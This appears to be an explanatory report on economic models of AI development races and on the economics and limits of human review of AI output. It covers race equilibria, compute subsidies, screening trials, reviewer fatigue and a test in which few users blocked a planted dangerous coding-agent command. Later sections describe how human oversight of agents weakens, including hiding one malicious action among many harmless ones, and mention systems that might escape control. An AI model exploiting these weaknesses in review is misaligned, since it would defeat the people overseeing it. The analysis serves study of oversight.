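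Polborn also describes an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), in which teams race to build the first AI and only the winning team's precautions determine whether there is a catastrophe. It mainly concerns how a team's choice of safety depends on what the team knows about its own strength and its position in the race.

Polborn and two colleagues later reached a different conclusion about crowded races in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and AGI becomes more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

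They also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical market size, each firm expects to lose from the arrival of AGI but races anyway. With fewer firms, each expects to gain. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

For example, suppose AGI carries a 30% risk of a catastrophe in which each firm would lose as much as the prize is worth. With two evenly matched firms, each expects to gain 5% of the prize (half of 70%, minus 30%). With ten, each expects to lose 23% (a tenth of 70%, minus 30%). If one of the ten dropped out and the risk fell only to 29%, that firm would expect to lose 29%, so it stays in.

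In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical market size. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because developers can spend more on safety as well as capability. Extra resources move each firm's frontier outward, but they differ from a safety discovery because a firm can spend them on either safety or capability.

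### When performance costs money

In the first example, danger was the only reason for a firm to limit its speed. Jensen and colleagues add another, because their developers have to buy computing power. Each developer pays a price r per unit and divides what it buys between safety and performance. Its odds of avoiding disaster are again s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ), and its performance is

p = B·X_p^β,

where X_s and X_p are the computing power it spends on safety and performance. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize of 1, a disaster costs every developer d, and in the main version each developer can cause one independently.

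Safety progress is a rise in A, which gives better odds of avoiding disaster for the same safety spending and performance. Jensen and colleagues concentrate on prices and subsidies, but their equations also show how developers would respond to a higher A. With two identical developers, α = β = 0.5 and θ = B = r = d = 1, doubling A from 10 to 20 leads each developer to spend 25% less computing power on safety and 40% more on performance. The chance of avoiding disaster rises from 83% to 88%, but would have reached 91% if their spending had stayed the same.

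The developers therefore offset about 38% of the fall in hazard by increasing performance and spending less on safety. They keep part of the gain because higher performance requires extra computing power, which they still have to pay for after an advance in safety. If performance were free, the chance of avoiding disaster would be 69% whether A was 10 or 20, and competition would again cancel the whole gain.

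When the safety tax is heavy (a high θ), spending more on both safety and performance can make a developer less safe. Doubling both multiplies its safety odds by 2^(α−θβ). With α = β = 0.5 and θ = 2, odds of 12 to 1 fall to about 8.5 to 1. To stay equally safe, the developer must increase its safety spending faster than its performance spending.

When computing power gets cheaper for everyone, developers can afford more safety and more performance. Jensen and colleagues find that identical developers then become safer if θ is less than α/β, and less safe if θ is greater. They base this on numerical solutions for many parameter values, not a proof, but the algebra supports it, because A, B and r affect safety in their model only through the product A·B^(−θ)·r^(θβ−α). With α = β = 0.5 and θ = 2, a fourfold fall in the price of computing power exactly cancels the safety gained when researchers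 double A, the productivity of safety spending.

Unless θ is low, a small subsidy for only one developer's computing power can make disaster more likely. A large enough subsidy puts the rivals so far behind that the favoured developer can spend freely on safety, and the chance of disaster falls towards zero. This assumes that the prize is fixed. A developer that valued performance for its own sake might keep spending on it after its rivals had fallen behind.

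Subsidising the more careful developer can also backfire. Its rival may take more risks to catch up, and the careful developer's own safety spending may not offset them. A less careful developer with a comfortable lead has less reason to take such risks. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary by one of the paper's authors, concludes that changing prices alone doesn't look especially promising as a way to improve safety.

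### An experiment with pairs of players

Direct evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online to play rival technology companies. Their main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose between a safe option, which moved them forward one step, and an unsafe one, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more in that round. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had chosen the unsafe option, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their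 group.

Players chose the unsafe option 56% of the time whether the maximum was 60% or 90%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting data that people would play more safely with the higher maximum. The two groups' averages differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. A test of how much financial risk each player would accept didn't predict their choices either.

In the 10% group, players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more often than in either of the other groups. If the lower maximum stands for a safety advance, this looks like slight risk compensation. With a maximum of 60%, a player who made the average share of unsafe choices and won would face a 33% chance of a setback. With a maximum of 10%, that chance would be 6.4%, compared with 5.6% if players had chosen the unsafe option only as often as the 60% group did.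 The extra unsafe choices offset only about 3% of the fall in risk.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after players had behaved differently from the model's predictions. South Africans made up 69% of that group, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. In regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences from the 10% group were no longer statistically significant.

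The opponent's last choice was a better predictor. If it was unsafe, a player's odds of choosing the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high, after accounting for the player's own last choice and position in the race. Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and they caution that the association may not be causal.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who had just played safely were more likely to switch to the unsafe option if they were behind, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.11) when the regression left out the player's first choice. The estimates point slightly the other way for players who had just made an unsafe choice, who were more likely to repeat it if they were ahead.

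The experiment can't show how rivalry changes the use of a safety gain, because every player had a rival and none saw the risk fall during the game. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas in the models above a disaster hurts every developer. Players had only two speeds, so those who always chose the unsafe one couldn't have gone faster in response to lower risk. A better test would compare people playing alone with people playing against a rival, give both groups more speeds to choose from, and lower the risk for half of each group partway through.

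## Racing and pausing when safety research keeps advancing

In one-shot contests, such as the one behind the web app by Trager and colleagues, companies respond to a safety advance that has already happened. But safety research continues while companies compete, so a developer that slows down now may be able to go faster next year at the same risk. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, made roughly this argument in September 2026 when he called on developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up.

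The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh wrote two papers within two months of each other on how far competing firms would restrain themselves if no government required it. In one, faster safety research favours restraint, while in the other, firms push a technology further when it is less dangerous.

### A safety threshold that keeps rising

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). The safety threshold is the highest capability that carries no risk, and it rises at a constant speed g, between zero and one. When the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This risk may grow with the distance above the threshold.

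Each firm's profit is e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α is larger than β. If α is 0.15 and β is 0.10, a firm's profit rises by about 16% when its own capability increases by one unit, and falls by about 10% when its rival's does. If both firms advance by one unit, both profits rise by about 5%.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two plans. Under *racing*, both firms always develop at full speed. Under *pacing*, tied firms race up to the threshold and then advance only as fast as it rises. If they start a little above the threshold, they pause until it reaches them. If one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader chooses when to stop and wait.

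Racing firms get further above the threshold every year, so their hazard may keep changing. The *effective hazard* is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as profitable as it actually is. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, the effective hazard equals it.

If two firms race instead of pacing, they develop faster by 1 − g, so their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) a year. Pacing is an equilibrium, where neither firm would gain by changing its plan alone, only if the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is smaller, either firm would do better to race forever, whatever its rival did.

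A leader whose rival races regardless gives up more by slowing down. It loses (1 − g)α of growth, because its rival's progress hurts it either way. If the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, the leader would slow down anyway, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. If the hazard is between the two cutoffs, the firms could end up either racing or pacing.

The table uses the values of α and β above and a discount rate of 10% a year. The flat hazard is 0.03 a year anywhere above the threshold, and the rising hazard is 0.005 a year for each unit above it. These numbers are made up for illustration.

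| Speed of safety, g | Pacing needs at least | Racing needs at most | Effective hazard, flat | Effective hazard, rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.120 | 0.030 (racing only) | 0.036 (racing only) |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.060 | 0.030 (either) | 0.022 (either) |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.030 (pacing only) | 0.008 (either) |

Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive in both cases, but it rules out racing only when the hazard is flat. When the hazard is rising, a firm racing against a fast-moving threshold stays just above it and so runs little risk. The effective hazard falls almost as quickly as the growth the firm would give up by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard rises in proportion to distance from the threshold, and not too steeply, racing remains an equilibrium however close g gets to one.

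With the rising hazard, though, faster research makes the racing itself safer. Ten years of racing from the threshold carry an 18% chance of disaster if g is 0.2 and a 2.5% chance if g is 0.9. The firms are already at full speed, so they can't use the safety gain to go faster. With the flat hazard, the ten-year chance is 26% at any g, and faster research helps only if it leads the firms to pace.

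When racing and slowing down are both possible outcomes, firms can get stuck in the worse one, racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses about 1.5% of its value. In the same example, tied firms at the threshold would each be worth 16% more if both slowed down, but neither can get that gain by slowing down alone. Fernández Domingos and Han found that a simple evolutionary model, with a few strategies that respond to the rival, could reproduce the patterns in their race experiment.

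Firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if the other breaks away. But cooperation between firms is not always safe. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under some conditions, both firms can earn more by taking turns to develop above the threshold than by pacing. The flat-hazard example meets these conditions at g = 0.6. Taking turns in this way carries a risk of disaster that pacing would avoid.

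### When the danger comes from advancing

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), assumes that only advancing the technology is dangerous. It is as if disaster strikes at some unknown level of capability, so a firm that has reached a level safely can stay there without further risk. The two firms in the model advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart.

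A firm deciding whether to go a little further compares the proportional gain in its profit with the hazard. Suppose two firms reach the point where the hazard equals the proportional gain each would get if its rival stood still. If one stops there, the other sees this and has no reason to continue. Each firm can therefore end the race by stopping, and neither goes beyond this point in any equilibrium. At least one firm goes as far as a monopolist would. Fudenberg and Koh model the monopolist as a firm whose rival never advances from its starting position.

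A lower hazard moves both limits outward. For example, suppose the proportional gain at capability t is b/t and the hazard is h·t. The gain doesn't depend on the rival's capability, so the two limits coincide and the firms stop at

t = √(b/h).

Halving h moves the stopping point 41% further out. The cumulative hazard up to that point is h·t²/2, which equals b/2 regardless of h. If b is 0.2, the probability of survival is 90.5% both before and after the safety advance. It would have risen to 95.1% if the firms had stopped at the old point.

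The firms compensate fully, as Trammell's k = 0 developer did, because their profit has constant elasticity. If the gain were b/t², extra capability would lose its value sooner, so halving h would move the stopping point out by only 26% and lower the cumulative hazard by 21%.

Firms can also more than offset a safety improvement by advancing further. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms compete for shares of a prize that grows with capability, and the hazard rises exponentially. With one set of their numbers, the gain for tied firms is constant at 0.8 and the hazard starts at 0.2. If the firms advance to the upper limit, the cumulative hazard is 1.5 and they survive with probability 0.22. Halving the hazard at every level raises that limit by half, and the probability of surviving to the new limit is only 0.17. If the hazard had started at 0.8, the firms wouldn't have advanced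 at all.

### Why the two models disagree

The two papers differ in how they treat safety progress, as well as in whether the danger comes from having a technology or from advancing one. The source of the danger therefore may not be why firms show restraint in the first case and use up safety gains in the second. In *Racing to Ruin*, safety research doesn't continue during the race, so a safety advance can only be a lower hazard at given levels of capability.

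The same kind of advance weakens restraint in the threshold model. Suppose the flat hazard above the threshold is 0.03, g is 0.6 and the firms are pacing on the threshold, where they face no risk. If a new method halves the hazard to 0.015, pacing is no longer an equilibrium. The firms race and face a 1.5% yearly risk.

Raising the threshold has the opposite effect. With the original hazard of 0.03, tied firms that start above the threshold will pause if it can catch up with them within about 2.4 years, and race if the wait is longer. If they start 2 units above it, the wait is 3.3 years, so they race, and a disaster is certain sooner or later. A safety advance that raises the threshold by 0.6 units shortens the wait to 2.3 years. The firms now pause, face a total hazard of 0.07 while they wait, and then pace without risk. The advance reduces their risk directly and also makes them more careful,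 the reverse of risk compensation.

Much therefore depends on whether safety research makes moderately capable systems safe or makes reckless development less deadly. The first kind of research is like the database firm's backup service, which improved safety only at low speeds.

The effect of a pause still depends on the source of the danger. If existing systems are dangerous, for example because criminals can misuse them every day, a pause leaves that danger in place until safety research catches up. If the danger comes from training a more capable system that might escape control, a pause removes it at once, even without further safety research. AI developers could easily face both kinds of danger.

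The case for pacing also depends on the threshold rising at the same speed whatever the firms do. Safety researchers may need access to the most capable systems, so a pause could slow their work. Suppose the threshold rose at 0.6 while the firms raced but only at 0.2 while they paced. With the flat hazard of 0.03, pacing would then be worth less to the firms than racing. A firm could also speed up safety research by moving computing power to it, as in Gan's calibrated model of a single company.

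Fudenberg and Koh also assume that the hazard never rises faster than in proportion to the distance above the threshold. If the hazard started at zero and accelerated, a small step above the threshold would carry almost no risk, and firms would have a reason to settle slightly above it. Firms would also have to agree on where the threshold was. In the model, both firms know exactly where it is, but real developers disagree about how dangerous their present systems are.

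### Hidden progress

A firm is more willing to slow down if it can see whether its rival is doing the same. In an extension of the threshold model, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm's new capability stays secret and earns nothing until the firm deploys it after a fixed lag. A firm can then race for the whole lag before its rival finds out. The rival may respond by racing too, but it never catches up.

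With the flat hazard of 0.03 and g at 0.6, firms can sustain pacing with lags of up to 3.9 years. If a safety advance cut the hazard to 0.022, the longest workable lag would fall to about nine months. The lower hazard makes cheating more attractive, so firms need quicker information about each other to keep pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag, and give the testing organisation METR as an example.

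Information is less clearly helpful in *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. If the delays are long enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, although it wouldn't be if the firms could see each other stop immediately. With short enough delays, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm wants the other to stop first.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm isn't sure whether its rival is rational or a type that never stops. If trust is low, rational firms race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse. A firm that would have stopped immediately may prefer to keep going until it confirms that its rival has stopped, because it can now confirm this sooner. If detection becomes faster still, stopping immediately becomes an equilibrium again.

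### Deploying now or waiting

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies rival states that may deploy a risky technology before learning how to minimise its risks. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's summary, making the riskiest technologies safer helps less, or even does harm, when the competitors aren't yet deploying them. The effect therefore depends partly on how much each state fears losing to the other.

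For example, suppose a state can deploy a cautious version of a weapon, which carries no risk of disaster, or a powerful version, which raises its chance of winning by 40 percentage points. A disaster would do the state 100 units of harm. Losing to its rival would do 30 units if the two are moderately hostile and 60 if they are very hostile. The powerful version therefore reduces the expected harm from losing by 12 units for the moderately hostile state and 24 for the very hostile one, so the first deploys it when its risk of disaster is below 12% and the second when the risk is below 24%.

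| Disaster risk of the powerful version | Risk taken, moderate hostility | Risk taken, high hostility |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |

Safety research starts to reduce risk sooner when hostility is high. Reducing the powerful version's risk from 20% to 10% halves the risk that the very hostile state takes, because that state was already deploying it. The same improvement leads the moderately hostile state to deploy the powerful version for the first time. High hostility is still never safer in this example, and it is much more dangerous when the powerful version carries a 20% risk.

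Stafford and colleagues find that hostility also changes the effect of a close race. If rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state isn't very capable, the trailing state uses the risky technology only if it catches up. If rivals are very hostile and the trailing state is not far behind, it cuts corners in the hope of winning, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. In Fudenberg and Koh's threshold model, by contrast, a trailing firm can develop at full speed without adding any risk, because the hazard depends only on the leader's capability. Waiting for a rival is therefore safer for the leader than it would be if a less capable developer could also cause the disaster.

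## Human oversight as a cost and as a source of reliability

A developer can also make its systems safer by paying people to check the systems' work. How much checking it pays for voluntarily depends on who bears the loss when the AI makes a mistake.

Suppose unreviewed errors cause an average of $20 of damage per task, and seven minutes of review, which costs $7, prevents $15 of it. If the damage falls only on outsiders, such as people whose details leak from a customer's database, review is a *pure cost*. The firm pays $7 more per task than a rival that doesn't review, and its customers don't benefit. A firm with large profits could pay for review out of conscience, but competition shrinks those profits, and eventually the firm stops reviewing.

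If the damage falls on customers who can compare firms' error rates, those customers will pay up to $15 more for a reviewed task. A rival that stops reviewing saves $7 but has to cut its price by $15. Competition therefore leads firms to adopt and keep this *reliability-raising* oversight without any rule that requires it.

Most deployments mix the two cases. A botched change to a database may destroy a day of the customer's work and also expose the records of people who never dealt with the firm. The firm's incentive to review depends on the share of the total loss it bears through lower prices, lost customers or compensation. Liability rules can raise that share. The share can be low even when customers suffer all the damage, if they discover errors too late to trace them to the firm.

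### How much review a firm buys

Suppose a firm bears the whole $20, and the share of errors still undetected after h minutes of review is e^(−h/τ). The constant τ measures how slow review is. In every τ minutes, a reviewer finds about 63% of the errors that remain. The firm chooses h to minimise its cost per task,

20·e^(−h/τ) + h.

Setting the derivative to zero gives h = τ·ln(20/τ), which leaves a fraction τ/20 of the errors undetected. If τ is 20 or more, review costs more than it saves and the firm buys none. The last two columns of the table show a firm that bears only half the loss, or $10 a task. All the numbers are made up for illustration.

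| τ | Minutes, firm bears all | Undetected | Minutes, firm bears half | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 6.9 | 25% | 3.5 | 50% |
| 2.5 | 5.2 | 12.5% | 3.5 | 25% |

As tools improve, the firm that bears all the loss first spends more time on review and then less. Its reviewing time peaks at 7.4 minutes, when τ is also about 7.4. As τ falls from 5 to 2.5, reviewing time falls by a quarter while undetected errors fall by half. Someone who judged the firm's oversight by reviewer hours would wrongly conclude that it had become more careless.

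The firm that bears half the loss starts to review only when τ falls below 10. Below that value, it always leaves twice as many errors undetected as the other firm. For a firm that already reviews, halving τ therefore reduces undetected errors as much as doubling the share of the loss it bears. But a firm that bears none of the loss does no review, however good the tools are, unless review costs nothing.

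### Using the saved time for more tasks

The firm may use the time it saves to take on more work. At τ = 2.5 it spends 5.2 minutes on each task instead of 6.9, so the same staff can review a third more tasks. Each task has half as many undetected errors as before, so the total still falls by a third.

The outcome is worse if good reviewers are scarce and work is plentiful. Suppose the firm has one reviewer, who works 480 minutes a day, and more tasks than that person can check. Each task earns $15 before error losses, so the firm loses $5 on any task it doesn't review. With τ = 5, the firm earns the most by giving each task 4.8 minutes. The reviewer then checks 100 tasks a day and misses 38% of the errors.

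If a new tool halves τ, the best review time is 2.4 minutes a task. The reviewer now gets through 200 tasks and still misses 38% of the errors, so risk compensation per task is full and the total number of undetected errors doubles. The tool has the same effect as a second reviewer, and the firm has no more reason to check each task thoroughly than if it had hired one.

A shortage of work would limit the effect. If only 150 tasks were waiting, the reviewer could spend 3.2 minutes on each and would miss 28% of the errors. Each task would be safer than before the new tool, but total undetected errors would still be 9% higher. A better review tool therefore improves safety most in firms that can hire all the reviewers they want, or that have no extra tasks for reviewers to take on.

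### Less reading and fewer missed cancers

In a Swedish breast screening trial, radiologists using AI spent less time on review and missed fewer cancers. Researchers in the trial, called MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI decided whether each mammogram needed one reader or two, and it marked suspicious areas for them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, reports that reading workload fell by 44% while cancers found rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women.

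Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening missed 26.2% of cancers in the standard group and 19.5% in the AI group. Healthy women were equally likely to get a correct negative result in both groups. Cancers appeared after a clear screening in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the standard group, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% lower rate to an 18% higher one. Some of the extra cancers found might never have made anyone ill, and the trial didn't measure this or deaths from breast cancer.

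The people who run a screening programme partly choose how much work AI saves, because they decide how suspicious a mammogram must look before it gets a second reader, as the meta-analysis *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that Denmark's programme cut reading by 33.5% and found one more cancer per 1,000 women. A programme under more financial pressure could presumably cut second readings until it missed as many cancers as it did before using AI.

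Court work shows a similar pattern. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court may give the plaintiff a default judgment, but someone should first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI tool that helps people do this check. Reviewers who used it were 6.0% more accurate on average and spent over 25% less time on each requirement.

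### Whether a human reviewer makes the AI more reliable

Both studies compare people who have AI with people who don't. To find out whether oversight works, researchers have to compare an AI that has a human reviewer with the same AI on its own.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together, and in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

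The average combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments on two tasks. In identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the combination 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right only 55% of the time and the combination 69%.

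The reviewer in the τ example can only remove errors, but real reviewers also overrule correct answers. In the hotel review task, they raised the error rate from 27% to 31%, so a firm that wanted accuracy would have done better without them, even if their help were free. In the bird task, they cut the error rate from 27% to 10%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

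These experiments used AI systems that are now old, and their results varied greatly, for reasons the meta-analysis only partly explains. About 85% of the results came from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of answers, which is unlike checking a long piece of work by an agent. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that experiments should also give people a chance to learn, since reviewers may improve with feedback.

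Newer medical trials give reasons for the same caution. Sánchez describes one in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians were using the model as an adviser rather than checking its finished diagnoses, but a patient seeking the right diagnosis would have done better relying on GPT-4 alone.

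Reviewers also find it harder to spot an error once the AI has made it. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and made 12 of the 40 in the main test wrong, a much higher error rate than a real system would have, so the exact numbers don't carry over to hospitals.

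In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI. On cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they could see its output. A firm that tested its reviewers without the AI would therefore greatly overestimate how many of the AI's errors they catch. Warning people may not be enough to fix this. Forty-four physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice, though without an untrained group, the trial couldn't show whether the training had helped. In two studies of people judging AI answers, *Confirmation bias* (2025) also found it hard to help judges who knew the AI was usually right.

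### Choosing which cases to review

A firm can get more from its reviewers by sending them only the cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, calculate the reliability of such a system as

R = c·a + (1 − c)·a_h,

where c is the share of cases the firm accepts without review, a is the AI's accuracy on those cases, and a_h is the accuracy of the reviewers on the rest. Review raises reliability only if the reviewers are right more often than the AI would have been on the cases they receive.

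One study tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed kidney damage soon after a scan. Each system stated how confident it was, and cases below a threshold went to review. The aim was to find the threshold that needed the least review to reach 76% reliability with statistical confidence. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.5% and 72.8%. But Sonnet 5 needed review for 29.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 for 39.2%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to when it was wrong.

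With a better signal of this kind, a firm can employ fewer reviewers and still be as reliable. However, the experiment included no human reviewers. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, so no amount of review could raise reliability above 90%. For Claude Opus 5, the chosen policy would have met the target as long as reviewers were right at least 69% of the time. Reaching 69% may be harder than it looks, because reviewers would see mostly difficult cases and would see the AI's answer first.

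### Reviewer fatigue

Selecting cases may also keep reviewers alert. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a person who approves or rejects the actions of a coding agent. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until reaching a limit, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%.

Turan applied this to 125 actions, most of them dangerous or ambiguous. With a limit of 25 reviews, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, while sending every action to the reviewer let through 57%. With a limit of 50, the safest policy sent 72% and let through 22%, while sending every action let through 39%. An attacker could exploit this weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless requests.

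More review makes this system less safe because Turan assumed that reviewers tire in this way. The simulation shows how much fatigue could matter, but Turan says it isn't a study of people. Turan knows of no study that has measured how fast real reviewers tire when they approve agents' actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing work faster than people can check it, but it too offers an argument rather than a measurement.

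If fatigue depends on the number of decisions as well as the hours worked, the reviewer in the earlier example who went from 100 tasks a day to 200 would miss more than 38% of the errors. Each task would then be less safe than it was before the better tool was introduced.

Reviewers may also lose skill over months. Budzyń and colleagues, whose study Sánchez describes, followed 19 experienced doctors in Poland who look for growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. If the loss of skill is real, τ rises the longer a firm relies on AI, and a trial of a few weeks will miss the increase.

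*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and having them regularly work without AI. It also recommends that nobody review work if they benefit from its approval. Even a firm that bears the full cost of its errors may get poor reviews if the reviewer's bonus depends on how much work goes out.

### How developers oversee coding agents

Interviews give some idea of what people do outside experiments. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at the same company as the researchers, and nearly all used coding agents several times a week.

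The developers set limits on an agent before it started, planned the work with it and reviewed the results. They rarely watched it work, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. Their reviews were often far from complete. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others relied on passing tests, skimmed the changes, or trusted the agent because they didn't know the programming language. Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary adaptations to the amount of code that agents produce, rather than laziness.

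Developers checked the agent's work more when they had more to lose. One who had to answer for the code in meetings read and approved every line. Another, building a prototype for a demonstration, was happy to let the agent "run wild". This is consistent with developers choosing how much to review based on the losses they would bear themselves, although we can't tell from interviews with 17 people how common this is.

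Shortcuts such as relying on tests save a lot of time, but some errors will never show up in what the developer looks at. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a study by Wang and Wang in which people gave a coding agent feedback based only on its visible output. The agent never fully completed a task, because the people couldn't trace faults to the code that caused them.

The τ example left this out by assuming that enough time would reveal every error. Suppose instead that 30% of errors are invisible to the reviewer. The firm that bears all the loss then leaves 55% of errors undetected at τ = 5 and 42.5% at τ = 2.5, compared with 25% and 12.5% before. Faster review cannot bring the figure below 30%. To get below 30%, the firm would have to show reviewers more of how the agent did the work, which would probably take them longer to read.

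Competition affects individual users as well as firms. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee agents, participants checked less when the stakes were low or when they trusted the AI. Under time pressure, they prioritized finishing the task over understanding how the agent had done it. One participant said that people who didn't use AI tools would fall behind those who did. An employee under such pressure may skimp on review even when more review would benefit the employer, because the employer would notice a missed deadline immediately but might not discover an error for months.

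## When more reliable AI makes human review uneconomic

As an AI system makes fewer errors, a firm has less reason to keep paying people to check the system's output. If the firm stops checking, errors that reviewers would have caught reach its customers, so a more reliable system can do more harm than the one it replaced.

Suppose an error costs a firm $400, a reviewer catches 80% of errors, and each review costs $8. Review pays as long as

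error rate × detection rate × loss > cost of review.

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents. With these numbers, the two sides are equal at an error rate of 8/(0.8 × 400), or 2.5%.

| Error rate | Loss a review prevents | Does the firm review? | Expected harm per task | Harm plus review cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $16.00 | Yes | $4.00 | $12.00 |
| 3% | $9.60 | Yes | $2.40 | $10.40 |
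| Just above 2.5% | $8.00 | Yes | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Just below 2.5% | $8.00 | No | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 2% | $6.40 | No | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| 1% | $3.20 | No | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| 0.5% | $1.60 | No | $2.00 | $2.00 |

When the error rate falls from 5% to 2%, expected harm doubles from $4 to $8. At the threshold, harm jumps from $2 to $10 because review stops, and reviewers had been catching four in five errors. Harm returns to $2 only when the error rate reaches 0.5%, a fifth of its level at the threshold.

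The firm's own costs don't jump when it stops reviewing, because at the threshold it saves $8 on review and loses $8 more to errors. If it bears the whole loss, dropping review is reasonable. When review would prevent only $6.40 of harm, for example, nobody gains from spending $8 on it. But if the firm bears only half the loss, it stops reviewing at an error rate of 5%. Harm then jumps from $4 to $20, and half of the extra $16 falls on other people.

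As in crowding out, the firm uses the gain to spend less, but here the better AI is a worse safeguard than the reviewers it replaces.

### Rare errors are harder to catch

The table assumes that reviewers catch 80% of errors however rare the errors are. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more an automated system can do, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to step in when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies this idea to AI agents.

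Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this kind of vigilance. Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask its user to approve each command before running it. The company hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% blocked it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

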